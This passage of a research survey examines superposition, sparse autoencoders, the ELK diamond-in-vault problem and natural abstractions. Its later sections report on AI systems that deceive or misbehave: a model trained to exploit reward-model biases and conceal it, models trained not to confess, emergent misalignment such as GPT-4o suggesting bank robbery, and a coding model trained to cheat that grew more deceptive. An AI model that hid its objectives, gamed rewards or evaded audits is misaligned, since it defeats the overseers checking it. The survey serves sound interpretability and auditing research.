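| 2020 | Any function that assigns one number to an input; in practice a direction, often a single neuron | Some neurons, such as curve detectors, seemed to have one clear meaning |
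| 2022 | A property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron; in the experiments, one coordinate of the input | The older definition also admitted mixtures such as "cat plus car" |
| 2023 | A direction in a learned dictionary, together with its activation | Language models come without a list of properties, and SAEs return directions |
| 2026 | No single meaning: a property that a stated readout can recover, a structure with several dimensions, or a unit that depends on the chosen resolution | Latents split, absorbed one another and varied between runs, and some properties formed curves |

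Greenspan and colleagues favour the last meaning in the table. They compare the splitting of latents in wider SAEs to looking at a physical system at a finer scale, so which latents are the true features depends on the scale chosen.

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the thing that does the representing, from its content, what it represents. In 2022 "feature" mainly meant the content, and the direction W_i was its vehicle. By 2023 "feature" often meant the vehicle, and researchers had to work out its content afterwards. Many philosophers hold that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong. A latent whose content is "starts with S" is wrong when it fails to activate on "short", but if its content is whatever activates it, it can't be wrong. Researchers could call this failure an error only because they could check it against the word's spelling,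 which doesn't depend on the SAE.

The evidence from compression recalls the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1991 argument that a pattern in data is real if it permits a shorter description than listing the data point by point. He also allowed that the same data may contain more than one real pattern. By this standard, SAE latents can be real patterns in a model's activations without being the only ones, which would make the differences between dictionaries less surprising. Meeting the standard would not show whether the model itself uses those patterns.

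### The charge of circularity

The strongest criticism of the toy model is that it assumed what features are like. The experimenters supplied rare features, and the network's first step, h = Wx, gave each one a direction by design. The results therefore show that training will often make a network's features share dimensions if they are rare and each has a direction, but they can't show that a language model's features are like this.

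Dictionary learning inherited the same assumptions. An SAE describes activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, and Shi and colleagues point out that it can return a reconstruction even if the model's features don't have that form. The resulting latents therefore partly reflect the method's assumptions, which weakens them as evidence that the features are sparse and linear.

The assumption of linearity is especially hard to test because, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged, whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. They added that even non-linear examples can be described as linear with "more exotic features". A circular representation of the weekdays, for instance, could be one circular feature or seven ordinary features with overlapping directions. If researchers may choose the features after seeing the activations, almost no result could count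 against linearity.

Critics can also say that the mathematics was old. Compressed sensing and sparse coding both predate the toy model, and compressed sensing already had sharp transitions between successful and failed recovery.

The reply to this last point is fairly strong. In compressed sensing, someone chooses the measurements, whereas the toy network had to learn its own directions and could drop unimportant features to protect the others. The older theorems showed that a good arrangement was possible, but not that ordinary training would find one, or which features it would drop. It also isn't obvious how the sharp transitions in compressed sensing, which concern the recovery of a whole list, are related to those in the toy model, which concern individual features.

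The assumptions also had some independent support. Sparsity is plausible because most properties are rare in text and images. Elhage and colleagues cited word embeddings as evidence for linearity, since the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies near the vector for "queen". They also argued that a neuron can pick out a linear feature from the previous layer in one step, whereas a non-linear one would take several. These arguments support the claim that many features are linear, which is all that superposition requires, so a few circular features don't refute it.

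Elhage and colleagues defended leaving the definition of a feature open by citing the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In his book *Proofs and Refutations*, a class discusses Euler's formula, under which a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some pupils save the formula by declaring that this shape is not a polyhedron, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Others examine the proof to find the step that fails for the hollow cube, and end up with a better theorem.

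This is a good defence of changing definitions, but it also sets a standard for the changes. Allowing features to have several dimensions was the better kind of revision because it came with a test for distinguishing such features from combinations of simpler ones. Redescribing every awkward case as a set of exotic linear features would be closer to monster-barring.

The large-network definition of a feature has a similar weakness. Failing to find a neuron dedicated to a property in a network of any given size doesn't rule out that property as a feature, because a larger network might have such a neuron.

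Elhage and colleagues claimed that superposition was the "ground truth" of their toy model, not just a useful interpretation. They were right, and this is the main achievement of their experiments, which turned a vague suggestion into a mechanism with known conditions. But they assumed the kind of feature the mechanism applies to.

### The evidence from trained models

Several findings suggest that trained models use superposition. These include the car feature in InceptionV1, the many meaningful directions in word embeddings, and the output heads of language models, where there are more tokens than dimensions. Results from sparse probes also suggest superposition, although the researchers who used them did not claim to have shown that models have more features than neurons.

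These findings make superposition likely, but none of them shows how many features a hidden layer has. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much superposition contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model, compared with rotated features or accidents of training. Researchers can be as certain that superposition exists in toy networks as they are of anything in this field, but they have to infer its extent in language models.

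A decisive test would need evidence independent of any learned dictionary. It could start with a list of properties fixed in advance and measure how well a layer's activations predict each one. If the properties are uncorrelated, the shares of variance that linear readouts explain can't add up to more than m, the number of dimensions in the layer. A linear readout of an antipodal pair therefore explains half the variance of each feature, for a total of 1. With a ReLU and features that are each on with probability 0.1, the shares are about 0.89 each, for a total of 1.78 in a single dimension. In a language model, a total well above m would be direct evidence that the layer represents more properties than its dimensions could hold without sharing.

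Such a test would have to meet several further conditions:

- The list needs more properties than the layer has dimensions. The sparse-probing study used just over 100, whereas even the small model Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions in its residual stream.
- The properties should be close to independent. Otherwise, the list could grow indefinitely by adding combinations such as "French and about music".
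- The readout must be simple, such as one dot product and a threshold. A flexible readout could extract any number of properties from one dimension, for example the successive digits of a single stored number.
- The same test on a network with random weights should give a much lower total, since random layers already make many properties readable.
- Changing a property's direction should change the model's later computation in the expected way, to show that the model uses what the readout finds.

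Nearly independent properties are hard to find in natural text, so researchers might have to add them to the training data. They could then vary how common each property is and check whether the rarer ones share dimensions first, as the phase diagram implies. Alternatively, they could train a model without superposition, even one that performs poorly, and use its features as a reference for ordinary models, as Elhage and colleagues suggested.

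### Why failed recovery does not refute superposition

The poor results of SAEs since 2024 do not show that superposition is false, because SAEs can fail even when superposition is certain. On the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, one SAE design recovered almost none of the features, while another recovered nearly all. SAEs can also fail without superposition, since absorption occurs even when feature directions are orthogonal. Any prediction about an SAE depends on superposition and on assumptions about sparsity, linearity, training and dictionary width, so a failure shows that at least one of these is wrong but not which one.

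If failures of SAEs don't count against superposition, their successes can't be strong evidence for it, since a sparse dictionary may also usefully describe features that fit within the layer's dimensions without superposition.

The test with a fixed list could count as evidence against superposition. If researchers kept adding rare properties that the model demonstrably uses, and the total explained variance levelled off near m even with non-linear readouts, the layer would be storing about as much as it could without sharing. Polysemantic neurons would then need another explanation.

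## Whether the theory helps to match a model's concepts to ours

Even a complete list of a model's features would not show which of them correspond to the things people care about. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, call the search for this correspondence "ontology identification". An ontology here is the set of objects and states a system uses to describe the world. The problem began as a question about goals, before the toy models of superposition existed.

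### Goals defined in an outdated model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considered an agent whose goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each state in the agent's model of the world. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, the rule may no longer apply to anything. For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. He rejected this solution because people care about the world outside the sensors, and an agent that values readings may tamper with whatever produces them.

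He proposed translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and then applying the old utility function. His program searched for the translation that let each model replace the other as well as possible in predicting sensor readings and the effects of actions. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then learns that there are five. The best translation found in ten runs matched the ends to the ends and split the middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other position had 0, as most people would expect.

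De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also needs an explicit list of the states in both models, and a neural network doesn't come with one.

*Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes how an AI meant to make as much diamond as possible could go wrong, even with a seemingly precise definition of diamond as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the designers know nothing of nuclear physics and allow the AI to consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. When the AI sees evidence of nuclei, the simplest explanation left to it is that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling the AI's camera. It would then try to make diamonds in the world that contains the computer rather than in ours.

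The article suggests that an AI with a rich enough way of describing causes and categories might form a category for diamond by itself. Designers could then find that category and attach the goal to it. They might have to find it again each time the AI changed its representation. This could happen long before the AI discovered any new physics, because it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Some changes would also raise questions that the original goal didn't settle, such as whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the most common form of carbon, counts as carbon.

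This proposal is where a theory of features could help, because dictionary learning looks for categories that a model has formed by itself.

### The diamond in the vault

A decade later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) also used a diamond as its example, this time kept in a vault. The report, which presented the approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI that guards the diamond by operating complicated machinery. A part of the AI called the predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out actions whose predicted results look good to them.

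The danger is that people may not understand a plan's actions. If a plan lets a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the footage looks the same as if the diamond were safe. But to predict the footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the picture. Christiano and colleagues asked how to train a reporter, an additional part that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

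The obvious method is to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. To show how this could fail, they imagined that the predictor and the human raters each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables connected by arrows that show which depend on which. Two very different reporters would then do equally well in training:

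- The direct translator works out the value of each human variable from the predictor's variables. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes only the footage and actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The two give different answers only when people would be fooled. If the training labels include cases that fooled the raters, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the raters' mistakes.

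Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters. A direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, whereas a human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning. But translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator could be simpler if the predictor is large enough.

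De Blanc's method would make the same mistake as the human simulator if the old model had no state for a perfect fake. Suppose the old model has two states, one in which the diamond is there and the camera shows it, and one in which the diamond is gone and the camera shows an empty pedestal. The new model adds a state in which a thief has replaced the diamond with a picture of it. Because the translation has to preserve what the camera shows, it maps the new state to "the diamond is there". Under the old goal, a successful theft then scores as highly as a safe diamond.

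Christiano and colleagues called one part of their problem, matching the predictor's variables to human ones, "ontology identification". They did not know whether it made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited solutions from the public, ARC assumed that the predictor's and the human's Bayes nets reflect the same reality and that a correct translation between them exists. ARC worried that a search for any mapping that works might find the human simulator instead of that translation.

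### Units, labels and new situations

Building a direct translator for a neural network would involve finding the units in which the network represents the vault, working out what each unit stands for, and establishing that the match holds in situations nobody has checked. Dictionary learning helps with the first step by producing a list of candidate units. Its results are mixed, since latents split, absorb one another and change with the width of the dictionary.

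Even an ideal list of a model's features might not include one for "the diamond is in the vault". A predictor that stores what is at each point in space has no such variable, although the answer is a simple function of the variables it does have. A dictionary of its activations might contain a thousand latents for "diamond at this position", and someone would still have to specify which of those positions are inside the vault.

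SAE training does not label the latents, so people or language models have to label them by looking at examples. Most evaluations start from these labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that this makes it hard to separate how good a label is from how interpretable the latent is.

Human concepts enter the analysis when latents are labelled. Raters can describe a latent only with concepts they already have or can work out, as the Anthropic researchers worked out that one latent responded to encoded text. If a latent stands for something people have no concept of, they may give it the nearest familiar label or report that they can't interpret it. A language model that labels latents uses much the same concepts, because it has learned from human writing.

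The usual tests also provide little evidence about new situations. Suppose a rater labels a latent "the diamond is there", although it tracks whether a person would see a diamond. On ordinary footage, both descriptions predict the same activity. If one clip in a thousand shows a perfect fake, a test on ten random clips has about a 1 percent chance of including one. Even then, the tester would notice the mistake only if they knew the diamond was fake.

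Changing the latent while the model runs is a better test, but only if researchers check predictions on which the two descriptions disagree. Suppressing either kind of latent might remove the diamond from the predicted footage, but only suppressing a latent for the diamond itself should also change what the model predicts when a guard opens the vault and picks up the diamond.

Even with a dictionary, a penalty on complexity may not help to choose between the two reporters. Reading one latent is much simpler than reproducing human reasoning, so the penalty would favour the direct translator if it were the only reporter that could work that way. But a model trained on human writing or human ratings may also have a latent for what a person would believe, and the other reporter could read that latent instead.

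### The vault and correlated features

The theory of superposition has a more specific implication for the vault, because the toy models show what happens to features that nearly always occur together. The implication described below is inferred from those models, not observed in a trained predictor.

Suppose two features, "the diamond is there" and "a person would see it there", are both true in half of the training clips. In one clip in a thousand, a perfect fake makes only the second true. In the rest, neither is true. If each feature is 1 when true and 0 when false, the difference between them accounts for about 0.1 percent of their combined variance. When the toy networks had too few dimensions, they kept the sum of such a pair and discarded the difference. If a layer of a predictor did the same, that layer would have no separate record of the diamond, and no dictionary for it could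 recover one.

Whether this would happen depends on how much the difference matters to the predictor's task. In one example from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. A predictor has to distinguish the screen from the diamond to forecast that footage correctly. In the toy model's terms, this makes the difference between a and b more important, so training favors keeping it. If the fake screen never affects footage the predictor has to forecast, training doesn't favor keeping the difference.

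Even if the predictor keeps both features, along orthogonal directions of length 1, the L1 penalty in an SAE still favors merging them. When both features are present, separate latents would each have a value of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same vector with a value of √2, or about 1.41. On a fake, that latent can rebuild only half of the vector's squared length. The table compares three possible dictionaries with λ = 0.2, ignoring the slight shrinkage of latents that the penalty causes.

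| Dictionary | Loss on a real diamond | Loss on a fake | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A latent for a and a latent for b | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.2002 |
| One merged latent | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.1421 |
| A merged latent and a latent for fakes | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.1416 |

The dictionary that matches the true features has the highest loss. Merging the features gives a lower loss until perfect fakes make up about 13 percent of the footage. This happens because the features are correlated, not because of superposition, since their two directions don't overlap. Training an SAE with a limit on the number of active latents instead of an L1 penalty would similarly favor merging, because merging frees a latent for something else.

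The last dictionary in the table has a latent that is active only when a person would see a diamond that isn't there, which is the warning people need. But this latent lowers the average loss by just 0.0004, so an SAE with a limited number of latents would probably use it for something more common. Even if the SAE did learn it, raters would see a diamond on a pedestal in the clips that activate it, and would probably give it the same label as the merged latent.

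Raters could do better if they knew what had really happened. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that compares pairs of worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where the camera has been hacked. A human simulator gives the same answers in both. Researchers could stage such pairs and look for latents whose activity differs between them. This would reveal a latent for fakes even if nobody could recognise it from the footage, but only for kinds of tampering the researchers could stage.

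Researchers could also vary how often the two features occur together. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) did this with text, generating sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and controlling how strongly the properties were correlated. The same design in a simulated vault could show how strong the correlation has to be before an SAE stops separating "there" from "looks as if it is there".

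Another option is to avoid translation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the same vault example and examines whether the model predicts a visible diamond for the usual reason or an unusual one. An SAE could help with this without labels. In the calculation above, a dictionary with only the merged latent reconstructs real diamonds exactly and fakes badly, so an unusually large reconstruction error would suggest a fake. Real SAEs also leave large errors on many ordinary inputs, so relying on the error alone would probably cause many false alarms.

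### Reasons to expect shared concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that any capable system tends to form the same concepts as people. If true, it would make matching a model's concepts to ours much easier. John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to make the hypothesis mathematically precise. Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, illustrates it with a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion until almost all the information about their starting positions is useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful. This is true for any observer, human or not, because it follows from the physics of the gas.

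Wentworth and Lorell's main tool is the natural latent, where "latent" means an unobserved variable, as in statistics, rather than a unit of an SAE. A variable is a natural latent of a system if one can work it out from any of several separate parts of the system and if, once it is known, the parts carry no further information about one another. The energy of a gas comes close, since one can estimate it from different portions of the gas.

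These conditions guarantee a kind of translation, and in the exact case the proof is short. Suppose a quantity Q can be worked out from either of two parts of a system. Suppose also that another observer's model contains a variable M, and the two parts carry no further information about each other once M is known. Then M must determine Q. If it didn't, some uncertainty about Q would remain after M was known. Looking at one part would remove that uncertainty and so reveal something about the other part, which contradicts the assumption about M. The other observer's model therefore contains Q.

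In the vault, the guarantee depends on which parts one considers. If the parts are the pictures from two cameras and a thief can fool both, the pictures share information about whether a diamond appears on the screens. Any model that accounts for their agreement must contain that information, but it need not contain whether the diamond is there. A guarantee about the diamond would require including parts of the world that the thief can't fake, each of which shows where the diamond is. This is again an inference, but it suggests that "a person would see it there" could be as natural an abstraction as "the diamond is there".

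The guarantee also covers what information M contains, but not how M encodes it. M might determine Q through a complicated function, even if no direction or latent corresponds to Q. Wentworth acknowledges that the theory of natural latents explains much less about how to represent information than about which information has to be passed around. He proposes to learn more about representation partly by training networks on data from physical systems and looking for regularities in how they represent what they learn.

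He has not presented SAEs as the way to do this. In the discussion of the 2023 version of *The Plan*, someone asked whether neurons would still be the wrong unit once dictionary learning had removed superposition. The reply, apparently Wentworth's, was that he had not followed dictionary learning closely enough to answer with confidence. In the 2025 update, he wrote that most work called interpretability was not particularly relevant to his search for regularities.

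Some evidence suggests that different networks learn similar features. Curve detectors appear in many vision models, and latents from two one-layer transformers with different starting weights often matched. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* used a linear map to carry the directions of SAE latents from one language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, into the activation space of another, Google's Gemma-3. A language model trained to put Gemma's activations into words then described the mapped directions, and its descriptions reliably matched what the latents meant in Qwen.

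This is more impressive than a high correlation between activations, because the describing model was built for Gemma alone. But both models learned largely from human writing, so their agreement doesn't show that a system trained in another way would form the same concepts. Their agreement is also about what latents mean on familiar kinds of text, whereas the vault problem is about rare cases.

Superposition could make networks look less alike than they are. Suppose two networks each store features A, B, C and D in two dimensions, with one feature active at a time. One network places A opposite B and C opposite D, while the other places A opposite C and B opposite D. A ReLU recovers every feature perfectly in both. A common way to compare networks is to measure how similarly each network represents each pair of inputs, then correlate the two sets of measurements. The correlation here is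 −0.5, although the networks store the same features. The best linear map from one network's representations to the other's explains only half of the variance.

A dictionary that recovered the four features in each network would reveal the match. This is probably the clearest way the theory of superposition helps with comparing concepts, because it explains why comparing activations directly can fail and what to compare instead. The theory is less useful for comparing a model with a person, because a human ontology has no activations on which to train an SAE.

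### Reasons to doubt it

Different dictionaries can describe the same activations about equally well but divide them differently. In the absorption calculation, a family of dictionaries reconstructed the input exactly. If one dictionary has a latent labelled "diamond" and another divides the same information among several latents, good reconstruction gives no reason to attach a goal to the single latent rather than to the group.

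Greenspan and colleagues describe this as a mismatch of scales. They expect a trained network to distinguish structure in its data only down to some level of detail, while the width of an SAE sets a separate level. They want a tool that matches the model's level of detail and that people can also understand. These requirements may conflict, because a dictionary at the level people find most convenient could group together cases that the model treats differently.

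The design of an SAE also affects which concepts it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports that SAEs fail to recover concepts whose structure doesn't fit the SAEs' built-in assumptions, and that a new design revealed previously hidden concepts. It concludes that there may be no single design that suits every model. Someone who searches a dictionary for "diamond" and finds nothing therefore can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the SAE missed it.

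Lucius Bushnaq, who works on decomposing networks' weights, argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* against a more basic assumption, that the features a model computes with must form a dictionary for its activations. For example, a model might represent 1,000 towns by 50 properties, such as size and climate, each with its own direction. The vector for a town would be a sum of these directions, but a later layer might also detect that one town with a dot product and a threshold. The model would then use both the town and its properties as concepts. An SAE, however, can rebuild the vector from the properties alone or from the town alone, and the sparsity penalty discourages it from using both at once.

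Other critics doubt that human concepts are natural for a machine. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* accepted that natural abstractions exist, but not for concepts that depend on how a particular mind works, such as love and humour. A commenter on *The Plan* gave the example of "contamination", a word people use only for additions they consider bad, and so not for a pinch of salt that makes their chips taste better. To apply the word correctly in new cases, a system has to know what people would dislike, which is not in any list of physical properties. Both objections apply to the values that people would most want an AI to understand, though not to concepts like diamonds.

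A more capable system might also rely on concepts that people lack. Christiano and colleagues imagined an AI that predicts society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what individual people want. They worried most about messy differences, where a person would not recognise the model's way of thinking as a set of concepts at all. They thought some of the thinking in language models might already have no short explanation, and that models could become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities.

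They mentioned interpretability as one way the problem might turn out to be easy in practice. But they wanted a method that works however training shapes the model, and dictionary learning isn't guaranteed to, since it relies on the model's features being sparse and linear.

If a model did use alien concepts, some of them might appear in a dictionary as latents that nobody could label. But unlabelled latents are already common, and many of them may be products of the SAE rather than of the model. Researchers would need to show that such a latent recurs across dictionaries and that changing it consistently changes the model's predictions in the same way. That would show that the model uses something they have no word for, but not whether it matters to the diamond.

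## Whether the theory helps to read the goals of capable systems

A researcher could find a model's concept of a diamond and still not know whether the model was working to protect the diamond or to steal it. Superposition researchers were aware of this problem from the beginning. Elhage and colleagues were interested in toy models in large part because of safety. They thought superposition blocked the most promising way to show that a network won't behave in certain harmful ways.

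### The hope of a complete list

Behavioural tests can show that a model deceives people in some situation, but not that it never will. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues hoped to get further with a complete list of a network's features. A researcher with such a list could make statements about every feature, including those nobody had thought to look for. They considered this a significant step towards saying that the network has no circuits of a certain kind.

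A complete list of features would make it easy to check that a model has none for deceptive behaviour, but *Toy Models of Superposition* cautions that a model that has to represent the world will also represent the bad behaviour in it. The paper suggests a narrower claim, that none of the features for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. Checking this would require knowing the connections between features as well as the features themselves. Two layers with 12 million live latents each, the number in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, would have 144 trillion possible connections.

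Superposition makes it hard even to list a model's features. Without it, researchers could find one interpretable direction, remove it from the activations, and search what remains for the next. This method fails when features overlap, as they do in the two-neuron layer from the beginning of this account. Feature A lies along (0.6, 0.8), B along (0.8, −0.6) and C along (1, 0). Removing A's direction from C leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is B's direction at 0.8 of its strength, so the next search would find a single direction for both B and C.

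Elhage and colleagues found that features that occurred together were often orthogonal in their toy networks, so they considered whether one might understand a model by studying one narrow kind of input at a time. They doubted that this would be enough, because a claim about safety has to hold for all inputs, including kinds that nobody has examined.

### Where a goal could be

Even a complete list of a model's features might not contain its goals. Suppose two models have the same features, including one for "the user's claim is false" and one for "agree with the user". The connection between these two features is negative in one model, so it disputes false claims, and positive in the other, so it flatters people who are wrong. On a false claim, the feature for falsehood is equally active in both models, so the difference in their weights can be found only by analyzing the connections.

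A goal may also not be located in any one part of a system. People attribute a goal to a system when its actions keep leading to the same result as circumstances change. A delivery robot that drives around a fallen tree and takes the ramp when the lift is broken seems to have the goal of delivering its parcel. It might contain a representation of the delivered parcel and compare its plans with that. Or it might have many habits for trees, lifts and ramps, which training kept because together they get parcels delivered. The two designs behave alike wherever the habits suffice, but only the first has a part that someone could label as the robot's goal.

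In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth argued that training is likely to give capable systems a general-purpose search, a process that takes a description of a problem and looks for a plan to solve it. Because this process can work on many problems, it has to receive its current target as an input, so the target should be represented separately from the search machinery. People could then read the target. They could also replace it with a concept of their choice, which Wentworth called retargeting the search.

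The proposal assumes that training produces a search with a replaceable target, and that the system has a concept close enough to what people want. The second assumption is the translation problem again. Dictionary learning might help to read the target if the network stored it as a sum of a few directions, but it wouldn't show which part of the network does the searching. Experiments on language models have so far mostly tested whether latents or directions reveal a harmful disposition, which is a more modest aim.

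### Knowing about lies

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to secrecy, manipulation and the pursuit of power. In one test, they asked the model to forget a word. It replied that it had, although the word was still in the text it was processing. When they held a latent related to internal conflict at a high value, the model said that it could not forget the word.

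Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring too much from the existence of such latents. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. A model needs to know about lies to summarise a spy novel. The experiment with the forgotten word changed the model's answer. But like the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, it used an artificially strong push along one direction, and it doesn't show that a lack of activity along that direction caused the original false answer.

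To find out whether a dictionary can reveal an aim, researchers need a model whose aim they know and the auditors don't.

### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a language model with a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a human rater might. The researchers taught their model that these reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit those biases while concealing that it did. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

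The three successful teams used SAEs, prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and searches of the training data. An auditor who finds a suspicious SAE latent can look up the training documents that activate it. But the teams had several advantages at once, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributed the success largely to the training data. An auditor may not have data that describes the flaw so openly, particularly if the flaw arose as a side effect of training for something else.

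*AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI agent ordinary prompting and one auditing tool at a time, and measured how often it identified a model's hidden behaviour. The most effective tools used more elaborate prompting. Tools that read activations helped with some models. The average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and then learned from examples not to confess it. It stayed at about 34 percent for models trained on transcripts of the behaviour.

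An auditor with access to activations can also question the model, and most of the auditor's success may come from the questioning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model with a planted bias stated the bias and how often an auditor found it by prompting alone. *Pando* (2026) therefore varied whether a model's explanations of its own behaviour were faithful, absent or misleading, and compared each internal method with an equal budget of prompting. When explanations were faithful, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. When they were absent or misleading, gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input affects the output, did better than prompting.

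Despite these results, internal methods still matter for finding hidden goals, because the most important case is a model whose answers misstate its goals. But a successful audit of a model that readily reveals its goals is weak evidence about a model that conceals them. Planted objectives may also be easier to find than natural ones, because a short period of training on one theme leaves a concentrated trace.

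### A narrow lesson and a broad change

Models sometimes misbehave in ways that nobody deliberately trained into them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

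Wang and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to look for the cause:

1. They recorded each latent's average activity on 44 test prompts, before and after the harmful fine-tuning.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original model along the direction of each, and adjusted the strength so that at most 10 percent of its answers became incoherent.
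4. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, then read the texts that activated them.

The latent with the largest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to get round a model's safety training by assigning it a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other latents responded to sarcasm. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

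They proposed that a model learns many characters during pre-training, its initial training on a large body of text. Some of these characters are more likely than others to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them and makes their other behaviour more likely too.

The researchers chose these latents for their effect when steered, so that effect alone is unsurprising. Results that played no part in the selection are better support. After training that rewarded insecure code, references to a "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in the reasoning steps that OpenAI's o3-mini writes before it answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open models. Steering individual latents made up to 62 percent of answers misaligned. Tracing the latents across a million web documents retrieved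 stories about villains and domination.

The toxic persona latent was also an early warning sign of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, the latent was already substantially more active at 5 percent incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible at 25 percent for health advice and at 75 percent for code. The latent also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored zero on the same misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

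This is a practical success for dictionary learning, and Wang and colleagues wrote that it made them more optimistic about the method. They also listed what had made the task easy: they already knew about the bad behaviour, they had prompts that reliably produced it, an automatic grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was so short that an SAE trained beforehand still worked. Even with only the fine-tuning data and none of the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were among the 100 that had risen most. But an auditor would then have had to pick out those four without a test to show which of the hundred mattered.

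A persona also differs from a goal. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with the "sarcasm/satire" latent did cause factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched the effect of any single latent. An active toxic persona is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it isn't enough to predict what the model will do.

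### Overlapping directions as the cause

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, attribute the spread of misbehaviour to the geometry of superposition. Fine-tuning that strengthens one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it. In the notation of the toy models, adding α × W_a to the activations raises the reading of feature b by α × (W_a · W_b). If both directions have length 1 and their dot product is 0.3, strengthening "bad car advice" by 5 raises "villain" by 1.5, whereas "villain" would not rise if the directions were orthogonal.

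Here the theory of superposition is used to explain a change in behaviour as well as to justify a method for finding directions. Some of the evidence from OpenAI is compatible with this explanation, since the directions of the ten latents were more similar to one another than those of random latents. But this overlap can have two causes. The network may lack the room to keep unrelated features apart, which would make the spread a form of interference. Or the directions may be close because the two features often occur together in text, as in the toy networks that placed correlated features side by side when space was short. In that case the overlap reflects a real association, and the explanation resembles the one about characters.

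*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) provides evidence that the spread can be avoided. A model can learn a direction that produces only the narrow misbehaviour if training penalises changes to its answers in other domains. Without that penalty, training settles on the general direction, which achieves a lower loss and better withstands small disturbances. Overlap could still help explain why training favours the general direction, but it evidently doesn't prevent the network from learning the narrow one.

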